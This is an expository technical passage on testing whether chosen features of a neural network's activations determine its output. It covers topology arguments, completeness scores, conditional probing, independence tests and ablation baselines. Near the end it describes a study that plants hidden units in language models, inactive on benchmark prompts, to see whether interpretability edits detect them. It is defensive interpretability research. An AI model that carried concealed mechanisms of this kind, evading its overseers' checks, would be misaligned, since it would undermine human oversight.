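Collisions must also exist at 16-bit precision if prompts are long enough. Llama-3.1-8B has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so specifying each token of a prompt takes about 17 bits. One activation of 4,096 numbers has 65,536 bits, enough to specify fewer than 3,900 tokens. There are therefore more 3,900-token prompts than possible last-token activations, so some of those prompts must share one. Five billion comparisons are far too few to find such a pair by chance.

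### Opposite points with equal readings

When the scope is every possible activation, a small number of probes always gives the same readings for some different activations, even if the probes are neural networks. This assumes only that the probes are continuous, meaning that small changes in the activation cause small changes in the readings.

The reason is the Borsuk–Ulam theorem from topology. It implies that at any moment, two opposite points on the Earth's surface have the same temperature and the same air pressure. More generally, for any k continuous quantities on the surface of a ball in k + 1 dimensions, there are two opposite points where all k quantities match.

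Suppose we have k probes and an activation with more than k numbers. We can draw a sphere of radius r around any state h, using any k + 1 independent directions. By the theorem, two opposite points on the sphere, h + u and h − u, have the same k readings. These states are 2r apart, and r can be as large as we like. For linear probes we don't need the theorem, because h + u and h − u have the same readings whenever u is perpendicular to all the probes' weight vectors.

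These two states are a counterexample pair only if their outputs differ. The outputs must differ if the late layers map different states in some patch of k + 1 dimensions to different outputs, because we can draw the sphere inside that patch. If the late layers are smooth, such a patch exists around any state where the output responds independently to k + 1 directions. Ten continuous features can therefore determine the output over all activations only if the output never responds independently to more than ten directions at any state.

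Without a continuity requirement, a single feature could encode all the activations and so determine the output. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.35 and 0.82 gives 0.3852, from which both numbers can be recovered. The same method can pack 4,096 numbers into one, but changing one early digit of the result can change one of the original numbers substantially.

### Directions that no probe reads

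Linear features have a simpler condition. They determine the output if and only if its gradient, the list of its rates of change with respect to each entry of h, is a weighted sum of the probes' weight lists at every state. Call a direction unread if moving along it leaves every reading the same. The gradient is such a sum exactly when the output's rate of change is zero in every unread direction. If the features determine the output, moving in an unread direction can't change it, so its rate of change in that direction is zero at every state. Conversely, if the rate of change is zero in every unread direction at every state, the output is constant along all those lines and the features determine it. If the gradient is not such a sum at some state, the features cannot determine the output over any region around that state.

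The gradient of the score in the three-number model is (2, −1, 0.1) everywhere. Probes for h1 and h2 do not measure the direction (0, 0, 1), along which the score changes at a rate of 0.1. A single probe with the weights 2, −1 and 0.1 would determine the score. If the late layers computed h1² + h2² instead, the gradient would be (2h1, 2h2), which changes direction from state to state. Determining that output would take two linear features or one non-linear feature, h1² + h2² itself.

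At the end of a language model, a matrix U multiplies the final activation to give each vocabulary item a score, called a logit. (This ignores a normalisation step just before U.) In Llama-3.1-8B, U has about 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. If U has full rank, meaning no column is a weighted sum of the others, every change in the activation changes at least one logit, so it takes 4,096 linear features to determine all the logits. Probabilities may need one fewer, because they stay the same if every logit rises by the same amount. By the Borsuk–Ulam argument, fewer than 4,096 continuous features can't determine the logits either, even if the features are non-linear.

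Requiring the features to determine only the top token, rather than every logit, does not help. Suppose the probes do not read a direction u, and moving along u raises some logits more than others. Far enough along u, the top token is the one whose logit rises fastest, and far enough in the opposite direction, it is the one whose logit rises slowest along u. These two states have the same readings but different top tokens. Comparing two particular tokens, such as "yes" and "no", is much easier because the difference between their logits is a single linear feature of the final activation.

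The counterexample for the top token may lie very far from any activation that a prompt produces. The weakness of a claim about all activations is that a probe set can fail because of states the model will never reach, or because of influences too small to matter.

### Measuring features to finite accuracy

No instrument measures with unlimited accuracy, so a claim about approximate readings would be more useful. *Knowability as Continuity* (Baltag and van Benthem, 2025) develops the logic of such claims for empirical science in general, where a measurement gives an interval.

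In their account, an output depends *continuously* on a set of features if we can find it as accurately as we like by measuring the features accurately enough. More precisely, for every state and every tolerance on the output, there is an accuracy such that any state whose readings match the given state's to that accuracy has an output within the tolerance of the given state's output. The required accuracy may vary from state to state. If, for each tolerance, one accuracy works for all states, the dependence is *uniformly* continuous, and we know in advance how accurate the measurements must be.

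Baltag and van Benthem give the example of a police officer who times a car over one kilometre. The speed is one divided by the time, so it depends continuously on the time. If the car takes 30 seconds, it is travelling at 120 km/h, and a one-second error changes the result by about 4 km/h. If it takes 10 seconds, the same error changes the result by more than 30 km/h. The faster the car, the more accurate the clock has to be, so the dependence is not uniform. But one rough measurement rules out extremely short times, and the officer can then work out how accurate the clock needs to be. Baltag and van Benthem prove that this always works for ordinary numerical quantities, because any continuous dependence between them is uniform close to a given state.

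A feature can determine the output exactly and still be useless to someone who can only measure it approximately. Suppose the output is 0 if the feature is a rational number and 1 if it is irrational. Every interval contains both kinds of number, so no measurement of finite precision gives any information about the output. A random probe would have a similar problem if the scope were an infinite list of activations spread densely through some region, because activations with almost equal readings could be far apart and have completely different outputs.

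Approximate readings also can't settle the three-number model's yes-or-no answer where its score is zero. Similarly, if the speed limit is 120 km/h, a sufficiently accurate measurement can always show that a speeding car is speeding, but no approximate measurement can show that a car travelling at exactly 120 is within the limit. A claim about the model's answers should therefore leave out states where the score is near zero.

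### When a continuous rule must exist

Exact determination does guarantee a continuous rule if the features and the late layers are continuous and the scope is compact. For activations, compact means bounded and including all limit points. An example is the set of all activations whose entries lie between -1,000 and 1,000, inclusive.

If the rule jumped at some reading r, there would be states h1, h2, h3 and so on in scope whose readings approach r while their outputs stay at least some fixed distance from the output for r. Because the scope is compact, a subsequence of these states converges to a state h in scope. The features are continuous, so h has reading r. The late layers are continuous, so the output of h is the limit of the subsequence's outputs, which differs from the output for r. Two states in scope would then have the same reading and different outputs, which contradicts determination.

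A clock shows why the scope must include its limit points. Let the state be the number of hours since noon, from 0 up to but not including 12, and let the feature be the position of the hour hand. The position determines the time exactly, but just before midnight the hand is almost where it was just after noon, so a tiny error in reading it can change the inferred time by nearly twelve hours. If we add midnight to make the scope compact, noon and midnight are a counterexample pair.

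A continuous rule on a compact scope is also uniformly continuous, and simple formulas can approximate it. In 1885, Karl Weierstrass showed that polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval to within any chosen error. Marshall Stone generalised this in 1937. In one version of his theorem, a collection of continuous functions on a compact set contains the constants, is closed under sums, constant multiples and maxima, and includes, for any two points, a function with different values at them. Functions in the collection can then approximate every continuous function on the set. Another version uses products instead of maxima, and it applies here to the set of all readings that occur. Any two different lists of readings differ in at least one feature, so polynomials in the features can approximate the rule to within any chosen error.

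*Beth definability and the Stone-Weierstrass Theorem* connects this result to logic. Stone's condition that any two distinct points differ in the value of at least one function corresponds to implicit determination, and the approximating formulas correspond to an explicit definition. In the logic that the paper studies, Beth's property is equivalent to Stone's theorem.

Like Beth's theorem, the result does not guarantee a short formula. A polynomial of degree 10 in 20 features can have 30,045,015 coefficients, and a rule that changes sharply may need a much higher degree.

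### How sensitive is the rule?

Requiring continuity rules out nothing on a finite list of prompts. A random probe gives each prompt a different reading, so we can choose a tolerance smaller than the smallest gap between readings, and any rule for getting outputs from readings then counts as uniformly continuous. But the tolerance would have to be absurdly small. If 100,000 readings fall at random in an interval, the closest two are typically about a ten-billionth of its length apart, and their prompts may have nothing in common.

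It is therefore more useful to measure the rule's sensitivity, meaning how much the output can change when the readings change by a given amount. In the four-state example, the random probe determines the answer exactly, but its readings of −1.45 and −1.20 belong to scores of −0.1 and 5.1, so an error of 0.25 in the reading can change the score by 5.2. The probes for h1 and h2 do not determine the answer, but they fix the score to within 0.2 on these states, and an error of 0.25 in the reading of h1 adds only 0.5. Most people would prefer h1 and h2, although they fail the exact test that the random probe passes.

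High sensitivity can also make a reasonable probe set unreliable. Suppose three probes on the three-number model read h1, h2 and h1 + 0.0001h3. Together they determine the score over all activations, because subtracting the first reading from the third and multiplying by 1,000 gives the 0.1h3 term in the score. But an error of 0.001 in the third reading then shifts the calculated score by 1. If h3 stays between −1 and 1, ignoring the third probe is better, because the resulting error is at most 0.1.

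A sensitivity claim might be that any two states in scope whose readings differ by less than 0.05 have refusal probabilities within 0.1 of each other. A single pair of states can refute this claim, and real data contain pairs with nearly equal readings, though not exactly equal ones. If both thresholds are set in advance, a random probe fails on any large and varied list of prompts.

### How many prompts would it take to check?

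Testing such a claim takes many more observations as the number of features grows. Suppose each reading runs from 0 to 1 and the output never changes by more than the largest change in any reading. We can then determine the output to within 0.1 by dividing each reading into ten bins and observing one state in each combination of bins, or cell. One feature gives 10 cells, two give 100, and 20 give 10^20. At a million prompts per second, observing a state in every cell would take more than three million years.

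The table shows what a billion prompts would provide if their readings were spread evenly over the cells.

| Features | Cells | States per cell | Expected pairs of states in the same cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 10 million | 5 × 10^15 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 5 × 10^12 |
| 10 | 10^10 | 0.1 | 50 million |
| 20 | 10^20 | 10^−11 | 0.005 |

With ten features, most cells are empty, but there are still millions of pairs to compare. With 20 features, a billion prompts would probably not contain a single pair in the same cell, so the test would find no violations only because it had nothing to compare.

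The number of cells needed grows quickly as the output becomes more sensitive to the readings. If the output can change twice as fast as the readings, the bins must be half as wide. For twenty features, this raises the number of cells from 10^20 to 20^20, about a million times as many. For the same reason, statistical tests of sufficiency depend on assumptions about how smooth the rule is.

Features tend to be correlated in real prompts, so most of the data falls into a small fraction of the cells, where a team can make many comparisons. Other cells stay empty, and an unusual prompt may land in one of them. To draw any conclusion about the output there, the team has to assume something about how the rule behaves between data points, for example that it is linear or that its sensitivity stays below a stated limit.

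## How well can the output be predicted from the features alone?

The simplest tests don't change the model. A team runs it on many inputs, records the feature readings and the output for each, and checks how well the readings predict the outputs. The result applies only to the kinds of input in the sample. It also depends on the predictor, because a weak one can miss a relationship and a strong one can find relationships that the model doesn't use.

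### The completeness score

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for how fully a set of features accounts for a classifier's decisions. Each feature is a direction in the activation space at one layer. To calculate the score, they

1. read the features from the activation,
2. train a small network, D, to turn the readings back into a full activation, and
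3. run the model's own late layers, g, on this reconstructed activation and compare the resulting class with the correct label.

The score is

completeness = (A_features − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the whole model's accuracy, A_chance is the accuracy of random guessing, and A_features is the highest accuracy g(D(P(h))) can reach over all choices of D. The score is 0 if the features do no better than guessing and 1 if they match the model's accuracy. In practice, D has two layers and 500 hidden units, and training finds a good D but not necessarily the best one.

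Yeh and colleagues score whole sets of features because a feature that scores 0 alone may still be necessary. In the exclusive-or model of m coin flips from the first section, any m − 1 of the flips score 0, and adding the last one raises the score to 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit by taking a weighted average of how much each feature adds to every possible subset of the others, which gives each coin flip 1/m.

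They also searched for directions that maximise the score, with a bonus for directions whose closest examples look alike. They first tried this on artificial images containing up to 15 shapes, of which only five affected the labels. People who looked at the image patches closest to each direction could identify all five relevant shapes, compared with an average of 3.9 for directions from principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation. On photos of 50 kinds of animal, the search found 53 features that together scored higher than those from any rival method, and much higher than those from the same search without the completeness objective.

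One classifier sorted film reviews into positive and negative with 90% accuracy. Four features scored 0.97, which means they predicted the labels with about 89% accuracy, since chance is 50%. Yeh and colleagues also added five phrases typical of one feature to the end of each review. Without added phrases, the average predicted probability that a review was positive was 0.52. Phrases of direct criticism lowered it to 0.10, and phrases of strong praise raised it to 0.68.

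"Four features" is a little misleading because the method measures each feature separately in every part of the input, which for the reviews was each ten-word stretch. In an image network whose layer has a 7 × 7 grid of patches, four features would give 196 numbers.

### Labels, decoders and random directions

The completeness score compares the features' predictions with the correct labels rather than with the model's outputs. Suppose a model classifies 90% of reviews correctly and the features also predict 90% of the labels, but the errors fall on different reviews. The completeness score is 1, yet the features and the model disagree on 20% of reviews. A test of whether the features determine the model's outputs should instead measure fidelity, which is how often the features' predictions match those outputs.

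Kazhdan, Dimanov and colleagues (2020), in *Now You See Me (CME)*, reported fidelity and accuracy separately. They trained probes for named concepts, then trained a simple rule, such as a decision tree, to predict the network's output from the probes' readings. On two networks that classified simple shapes, the rule matched the network on 100% and 99.3% of images. On a network that identified 200 species of bird, a rule based on 112 concepts such as wing colour matched it on 74.4%. That rule identified the species correctly in 70.8% of images, and the network did so in 82.7%. These accuracies would give a completeness score of 0.86, even though the rule disagreed with the network on about a quarter of images.

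Kazhdan and colleagues concluded that the bird network relied on information outside the named concepts. But their decoder misread at least four concepts in a quarter of the test images, and a rule given the correct concept values identified 96.4% of species. So the concepts were nearly enough to identify the birds, and much of the loss may have come from reading them badly. When the researchers read one shape network's concepts with an older method, fidelity fell from 100% to 24.5%. A low score may therefore reflect a poor decoder rather than insufficient features.

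A flexible decoder causes the opposite problem, a completeness score that is too high. D can work out the class from the features and return a typical activation for that class. The model's late layers will then give the right answer even if the model normally doesn't use the information D used, so running those layers doesn't guarantee that the score reflects the model's own computation. If the decoder is flexible enough to memorise its examples, even one random probe can fit a list of prompts perfectly, so the team must score the decoder on inputs it was not trained on.

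Testing on new inputs does not entirely solve the problem, because a large set of random directions can hold a lot of information. Suppose that activations for two classes scatter equally in all 4,096 directions, and that the centres of the two classes are 20 standard deviations apart. A hundred random directions keep about one-fortieth of the squared distance, which leaves a gap of about 3.1 standard deviations, enough to classify 94% of new inputs correctly. If the model is always right, these random features have a completeness score of 0.88.

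A team should therefore also score the same number of random directions, at the same layer and with D trained in the same way. Yeh and colleagues compared their features with those from other sensible methods, which does not show how well random directions would do. TCAV, a method for testing whether a single concept matters to a class, already uses a random baseline. Yeh and colleagues explain in their 2022 review that TCAV measures how often moving the activation slightly towards the concept raises the score for the class. It counts the concept as relevant only if the result differs significantly from results for concepts made from random examples.

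### Information that the model does not use

An accurate probe shows that an activation carries information, but later layers may not use it. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probe accuracy with the effect of removing units in four image classifiers. They divided each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how active they were and how strongly they favoured one class, such as "bookcase". They trained a probe on each group to recognise the class, then set the group's units to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

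Probes did best on groups of units that strongly favoured either the class or all the others. Removing units that favoured the other classes did not stop the network from recognising the class. The group that was both most selective for the class and most active usually mattered most. Setting this group to zero in AlexNet's third convolutional layer lowered the correct class's rank by nearly 300 places for bookcases. For the junco, a small bird, zeroing any one group lowered the rank by at most 60 places.

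Hayne and colleagues removed one group at a time, so a group whose removal had no effect may have held a spare copy of information that the network uses. Later experiments using other methods still found a similar mismatch. In the study of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct described in the first section, few of the features that a truth probe weighted heavily were among those that most affected the model's answers.

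Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires both that a network carry information about something and that it use that information before the network can be said to represent it. In her example, a language model wrongly classifies the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it classified "waltzes" as a verb. A probe can show whether the activation carries information about parts of speech. To show that the model uses this information, the researcher has to remove it, leave the rest of the activation unchanged and check whether performance drops.

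Hewitt argues in *Conditional Probing and Usable Information* that developers often adapt a network to new tasks, and information it ignores now may matter after more training. That is a good reason to probe for unused information, but it does not support a claim that the features determine the current model's output.

### Is anything left in the remainder?

We can also ask whether the full activation would predict the output better than the features alone. If it would not, the output and the activation are *conditionally independent* given the features, which means that once we know the features' values, learning the full activation does not change the probabilities we assign to the outputs.

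For a deterministic model, the output and the activation are conditionally independent given the readings exactly when the readings determine the output. The activation fixes the output, so given the activation, one output has probability 1. Under conditional independence, the readings alone must also give that output probability 1. Conversely, if the readings fix the output, the rest of the activation adds no information about it. The equivalence ignores counterexample pairs that have probability zero under the chosen distribution of inputs. If the model samples its answer at random, conditional independence holds exactly when the readings determine the probability of each answer.

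*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) measures what an activation adds to a baseline as the difference in performance between two probes, one trained on the baseline alone and one trained on the baseline and the activation together. To test sufficiency, we can use the chosen features as the baseline and train both probes to predict the model's output.

Subtracting the accuracies of separate probes would not work as well. Hewitt's example is a four-word sentence in which "record" appears as both a noun and a verb. A baseline that looks at each word without its context labels three words correctly, or 75%. Another representation encodes only the exceptional case and gets one word right, or 25%. Subtraction makes the second representation look 50 points worse than the baseline, but a probe that receives both gets all four words right, so the representation adds 25 points.

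This correction changed the results for real networks. Previous work on ELMo, an early language model, had found more information about grammar in the first context-sensitive layer than in the second. For parts of speech, the gap was 0.04 bits when Hewitt and colleagues subtracted the scores of separate probes, but only 0.02 bits when they used conditional probes, because the word itself already provided part of the information that seemed to be lost in the second layer.

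Hewitt and colleagues measure what they call *usable information*, which depends on the kinds of predictor that the researcher allows. In a standard measure of information, an encrypted document tells us as much about its topic as the original does, since decryption is possible in principle. Usable information counts only what the allowed predictors can extract. If V is the set of allowed predictors, the remaining uncertainty is

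H_V(Y | R) = the lowest average of −log f(Y | R) over all predictors f in V

Here f(Y | R) is the probability the predictor assigns to the output Y that occurs, given the information R. The usable information the activation adds is H_V(Y | P(h)) − H_V(Y | P(h), h).

If V contains every possible predictor, this quantity is zero exactly when the features determine the output, apart from cases of probability zero. If V contains only linear probes, it can be positive when the features determine the output and zero when they don't. For example, suppose a feature h1 is −1, 0 or 1 with equal probability, the answer is yes unless h1 = 0, and the activation also contains h2 = h1². The feature determines the answer, but a linear probe can't use h1 to predict it and can use h2 to predict it perfectly, so adding the activation gains 0.92 bits. Now suppose that h1 and h3 are independent, each 1 or −1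 with equal probability, and the answer is yes when they are equal. The answer is independent of h1, but the quantity is zero because a linear probe gains nothing from h3 either.

A conditional linear probe is still useful for testing the claim that the features make the output easy to predict, not only possible to predict. A more flexible probe should also be tested.

### Searching for sufficient directions

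Sufficient dimension reduction, a branch of statistics, starts without any chosen features. It looks for directions in the input, here the activation, such that the output is independent of the input given the input's components along those directions. The ideal result is the *central subspace*, which is the intersection of all the subspaces that meet this condition, provided that the intersection meets it too.

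A central subspace may not exist, as *On dimension reduction in conditional dependence models* (2025) points out. In the three-number model from the first section, the score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3. If h3 equals h1 in all the data, the single feature 2.1h1 − h2 determines the score, and so does 2.1h3 − h2. The lines along these two directions meet only at zero, so there is no central subspace. A central subspace exists if the activations have a probability density that covers a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points.

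Glaws, Constantine and Cook (2017), in *Inverse regression for ridge recovery*, studied inverse regression when the output is a fixed function of the input, as it is in a neural network. The task is then to find out whether the output can be computed from a few linear components of the input, which is the condition for linear features to determine it.

One method, sliced inverse regression, divides the outputs into ranges, averages the inputs within each range, and looks for the directions along which the averages differ. If h1, h2 and h3 are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, the states with scores near 5 have an average of about (2, −1, 0.1), which are the weights in the score.

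If the output were h1² instead, the positive and negative values of h1 would cancel, every average would be zero, and the method would find nothing. Sliced average variance estimation avoids this failure by comparing the spread of the inputs within each range. Glaws and colleagues show that both methods can still miss important directions, and that some input distributions, such as a uniform one over a box, can make irrelevant directions look relevant. With a limited sample, a direction with a small real effect, such as h3 in the three-number model, is hard to tell from noise. Activations from real prompts may not follow a distribution that suits these methods, so the directions they find still need testing.

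### A coefficient that equals 1 under determination

We can also measure the share of the output's variance that the features explain. As *Measures of independence and functional dependence* (2022) notes, this share is 1 exactly when the output is a function of the features. In the three-number model, if the four states in the first section's table are equally likely, the features h1 and h2 explain 99.8% of the variance in the score but only a third of the variance in the yes-or-no answer. The second share is lower because h1 and h2 do not determine the answer in two of the four states.

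Features with a share of 0 can still affect the output, for example by changing its spread but not its average. *A simple measure of conditional dependence* (Azadkia and Chatterjee, 2019) introduces a coefficient that detects such effects. It combines measures of how well the features predict whether the output is at or above each possible threshold. The coefficient is 0 exactly when the output is independent of the features and 1 exactly when the output is a function of them, apart from cases of probability zero.

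To estimate the coefficient from n observations, we rank the outputs from lowest to highest and find each state's nearest neighbour, meaning the state with the most similar readings. If the features determine the output smoothly, neighbours should have similar ranks. With R for a state's rank, R′ for its neighbour's rank and L for the number of outputs at least as high as the state's own, the estimate is

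Σ (n · min(R, R′) − L²) / Σ L(n − L)

The next table applies this to the four states, using h1 and h2 and then the random probe from the previous section.

| State (h1, h2, h3) | Score | Rank | Neighbour's rank, using h1 and h2 | Neighbour's rank, using the random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, −1) | −0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| (3, 1, −1) | 4.9 | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| (3, 1, 1) | 5.1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

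With one copy of each state, the estimate is 0.2 for h1 and h2 and −1 for the random probe. If the four states are equally likely, the true values are 0.6 for h1 and h2 and 1 for the random probe. The random probe has the perfect value because it gives every state a different reading. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that the estimate always approaches the true value as the sample grows, but in a case like this, getting close requires repeated observations of the same states. The estimate's error is helpful for judging probes because it penalises features whose similar readings lead to very different outputs.

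The coefficient also has a conditional version, which measures how much some variables add to others in predicting the output. It can measure what one more candidate feature adds to the chosen set, but it is not useful for measuring what the whole activation adds. Because the activation always determines the output, the value is 1 if the features are insufficient and undefined (zero divided by zero) if they are sufficient. Azadkia and Chatterjee use the conditional version to build feature sets, adding the most helpful feature at each step and stopping when none helps. In the exclusive-or example, no single coin flip helps, so the procedure stops before adding any. They suggest adding several features at a time if there is enough computing time, but here that would help only if the group were large enough to include every flip.

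A more general problem is that the estimate improves slowly with more data when there are many variables. Azadkia and Chatterjee prove that, under a smoothness assumption, the error shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/k), where k is the total number of variables. They believe this is the true rate for continuous variables. At that rate, with 20 variables, a million times as much data would only halve the error.

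### No test works for every distribution

A team might want a formal test that rejects the claim of sufficiency when the remainder carries information about the output. A test is valid at the 5% level if it rejects a true claim at most 5% of the time, and its power is how often it rejects a false claim.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test of conditional independence is useful for continuous features if it must be valid for every continuous distribution. If such a test rejects true claims of conditional independence at most 5% of the time, it also rejects each false claim at most 5% of the time, however large the sample, so it does no better than rejecting at random without looking at the data.

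The proof hides the remainder in the far digits of the features. Suppose that a feature reading is 0.35, the remainder is 0.82, and the output depends on both, so the feature is insufficient. Now change the reading to 0.350000000082. The new reading contains the remainder, so it is sufficient by itself. If we make the same tiny change throughout the data, almost any test will give nearly the same result as before. A test that often rejected the original feature would therefore often reject the new one, which is sufficient, so the test would not be valid. (The full proof uses binary digits, adds a little noise to make the distribution continuous, and handles tests that are sensitive to tiny changes.)

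The theorem is compatible with the result that Azadkia and Chatterjee's estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows. The estimate does so for each distribution separately, but no single sample size is large enough for all of them.

The theorem assumes that the variables have a joint probability density. A score that the model computes exactly from its activation has no joint density with that activation. But Shah and Peters note that the theorem still holds if the output is discrete, such as yes or no. It does not hold if the features take only a few values, because a team can then test for independence separately at each value.

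There are several ways to make testing possible for continuous features, and each requires an assumption. One is to limit how sharply the output can change with the readings, which rules out information hidden in far digits. Another is to assume that the features can predict averages accurately. Shah and Peters use this in a test with three steps:

1. Predict the output from the features and record the errors.
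2. Predict the remainder from the features and record the errors.
3. Multiply each pair of errors and check whether the products average zero.

The test is approximately valid for large samples if the product of the two predictions' mean squared errors shrinks faster than 1/n, where n is the number of prompts, and some milder conditions hold. For 10,000 prompts, mean squared errors well below 0.01 would be small enough. These errors measure how far each prediction is from the best possible one, so they can be small even when the output is noisy.

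In the three-number model, if h3 is independent of h1 and h2 and averages zero, the best prediction of the score from h1 and h2 is 2h1 − h2, with an error of 0.1h3. The error in predicting h3 from h1 and h2 is h3 itself. The product of the two errors therefore averages 0.1 times the variance of h3, and with a large enough sample the test will detect that the features are insufficient. If the score contained h3² instead of h3, and h3 were symmetrically distributed around zero, the product would average zero and the test would miss the dependence. The team could catch it by also testing h3², but it has to choose these additions before looking at the data.

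A team can also run a test if it knows how the remainder is distributed for each set of readings. It can then draw new remainders from that distribution and check whether the real ones are more closely related to the output than the new ones are. Nobody knows this distribution for activations from ordinary prompts, but a team can choose it by intervening in the model to set the activations itself.

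## Does the model behave the same when only the chosen features are kept?

A team that can edit a model's activations can test sufficiency without training a separate predictor. It keeps the chosen features, replaces the rest of the activations, runs the model's later layers, and compares the output with the original. The result depends heavily on what the team uses as the replacement and how it measures the change in output.

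### How the test works

A keep-only test has five steps:

1. Decompose the activation into parts, one for each candidate feature.
2. Keep the parts that belong to the chosen features.
3. Replace everything else with a baseline, a fixed value such as zero or the average over many inputs.
4. Run the rest of the network on the edited activation.
5. Compare the new output with the original on inputs that played no part in choosing the features. The usual measures are KL divergence, loss on the correct answer, and accuracy.

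The three-number model's score is 2h1 − h2 + 0.1h3. Keeping h1 and h2 and setting h3 to zero changes the score to 2h1 − h2.

| State (h1, h2, h3) | Original score | Score with h3 = 0 | Original answer | Answer with h3 = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 1, 1) | 0.1 | 0 | yes | no |
| (0.5, 1, −1) | −0.1 | 0 | no | no |
| (3, 1, 1) | 5.1 | 5 | yes | yes |
| (3, 1, −1) | 4.9 | 5 | yes | yes |

One answer in four has changed, although the average KL divergence is only about 0.0006 nats.

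The test detects every counterexample pair in its sample. The top two states have the same readings, so both turn into (0.5, 1, 0) and get the same new output. Their original outputs differ, so the edit must change at least one of them. If the edit changes no output in the sample, the chosen features determine the output on those states, and the edited model is an explicit rule for computing it. Similarly, if no score moves by more than 0.1, two sampled states with equal readings have scores within 0.2 of each other. A small average change gives no such guarantee, because it can include a few large changes.

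### What to put in place of the remainder

Zero is often not a neutral value for a removed feature. Suppose h3 always lies between 49 and 51, so that it adds about 5 to every score. The state (0, 1, 51) has a score of 4.1 and the answer yes. Setting h3 to zero gives −1 and the answer no, while setting it to its average of 50 gives 4 and the answer yes. The probes for h1 and h2 determine the score to within 0.2 on these states, so the test gives the right verdict with the average but not with zero.

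Replacing an activation with its average keeps whatever is constant across the prompts and erases only what varies, which can change which parts of a model count as necessary. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) gives an example from a tiny transformer compiled from a program rather than trained. The program reports what share of the characters so far are x's. One connection in the network carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every input. If we replace its value with the value from another input, nothing changes, so the connection seems unnecessary. If we replace it with zero, the positions disappear and the program fails. Both results are correct, but the first test takes the positions as given, while the second counts supplying them as part of the model's task.

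Zero is usually the harsher baseline for the removed components. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that researchers had to keep more components to maintain good performance when they used zero, probably because later layers received values unlike any in training.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate two ways that replacing a component's value does damage. It deletes information about the prompt, which is the effect the researcher wants to measure. But the new value can also insert false information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or ends up in an incoherent state. They call this spoofing, and to reduce it they use gradient descent to find the constant that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small with sentences in which Mary and John go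 to a store, Mary gives an apple to someone, and the model has to supply "John". For a typical component, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero, 33% as much as the average value, and 18% as much as a value from a random other prompt. Most of the damage under these usual baselines therefore came from the replacement value rather than the missing information.

The gap persisted when only a small part of the model was kept. With 1,000 connections, the best set found for the optimal constant had a KL divergence 62% lower than the best set for the average and 88% lower than the best set for values from random prompts. The benchmark *MIB* (2025) includes the same kind of baseline, starting from the average and adjusting it for up to 1,000 steps.

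The optimal constant is the most generous baseline possible, but it is still a fair test of determination because it is the same for every prompt. An exact pass therefore shows that the kept features determine the output on the prompts tested. A value copied from a matched prompt doesn't guarantee this. If the matched prompt differs from the original by only a name or two, its activation can contain information about the original that the team meant to erase. Two prompts with equal readings may then get different edited activations, so a pass no longer shows that the readings are enough to determine the output.

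### How the measure changes the verdict

Studies of the sentences about Mary and John often measure the logit difference, which is the gap between the model's scores for the right and the wrong name. *Criterion I2* lists a recovery of 87% for a well-known set of GPT-2 components, above its 70% threshold. Miller and colleagues tested the same components with small changes to the method. They cut individual connections instead of whole components, replaced values at every token instead of selected ones, and used values from other prompts instead of averages. Some combinations gave recoveries above 100%, and others gave recoveries below 0%, meaning the kept components favoured the wrong name.

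The recovery score also depends on whether we average across prompts before or after dividing. Suppose the full model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.1 on another, and the kept components give 2 and 0.3. If we average the differences before dividing, the recovery is 56%. If we divide first, it is 175%, because the second prompt contributes 300%. Miller and colleagues found that this choice alone substantially raised the score for the GPT-2 components.

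Accuracy and loss have the same weakness as the completeness score, because they compare the edited model's output with the correct answer and not with the original model's output. KL divergence does compare the two models' outputs, but it can be low even when an answer has changed, so a team that cares about refusals should also count how many refusals change.

### Activations that no prompt produces

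An edited activation may be unlike any that arises naturally, even when the baseline is an average. For example, if one component of the activation is always 1 or −1, its average is 0, a value it never takes.

This can make sufficient features fail the test. Suppose h3 always equals h1 in natural states, so that h1 and h2 determine the score exactly. The state (0.49, 1, 0.49) has a score of 0.029, so the answer is yes. Setting h3 to zero lowers the score to −0.02 and changes the answer. This failure does not refute the claim that h1 and h2 are sufficient in natural states, because h3 no longer equals h1 in the edited state.

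Unnatural activations can also produce a pass that misleads about how the model works. Suppose a different model's score is h3 plus the output of a spare unit. The unit outputs h1 − h3 if the two differ by more than 0.5, and zero otherwise. In natural states h3 equals h1, so the unit outputs zero and the score comes from h3. If we keep h1 and set h3 to zero, the unit outputs 3 in a state with h1 = 3, and the score is correct. The test correctly shows that h1 determines the score on these states, but the model does not normally compute the score from h1.

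Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, call a shift of this second kind "pernicious", as opposed to harmless shifts along directions that don't affect the later layers. They found that all three common kinds of edit they examined produced unnatural activations.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden units in four language models to test whether a researcher could detect the pernicious kind. The units were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' normal answers did not change. Most of the edits pushed the model from one answer to another, for example from "he" to "she", but the same problem applies to keeping only a few features. Measuring how far the edited activation lies from natural ones is an obvious safeguard, but on the pronoun task two standard measures of this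 distance did worse than chance at picking out the successes that relied on planted units. The edited activations in those cases tended to lie closer to natural ones than in the other successes.

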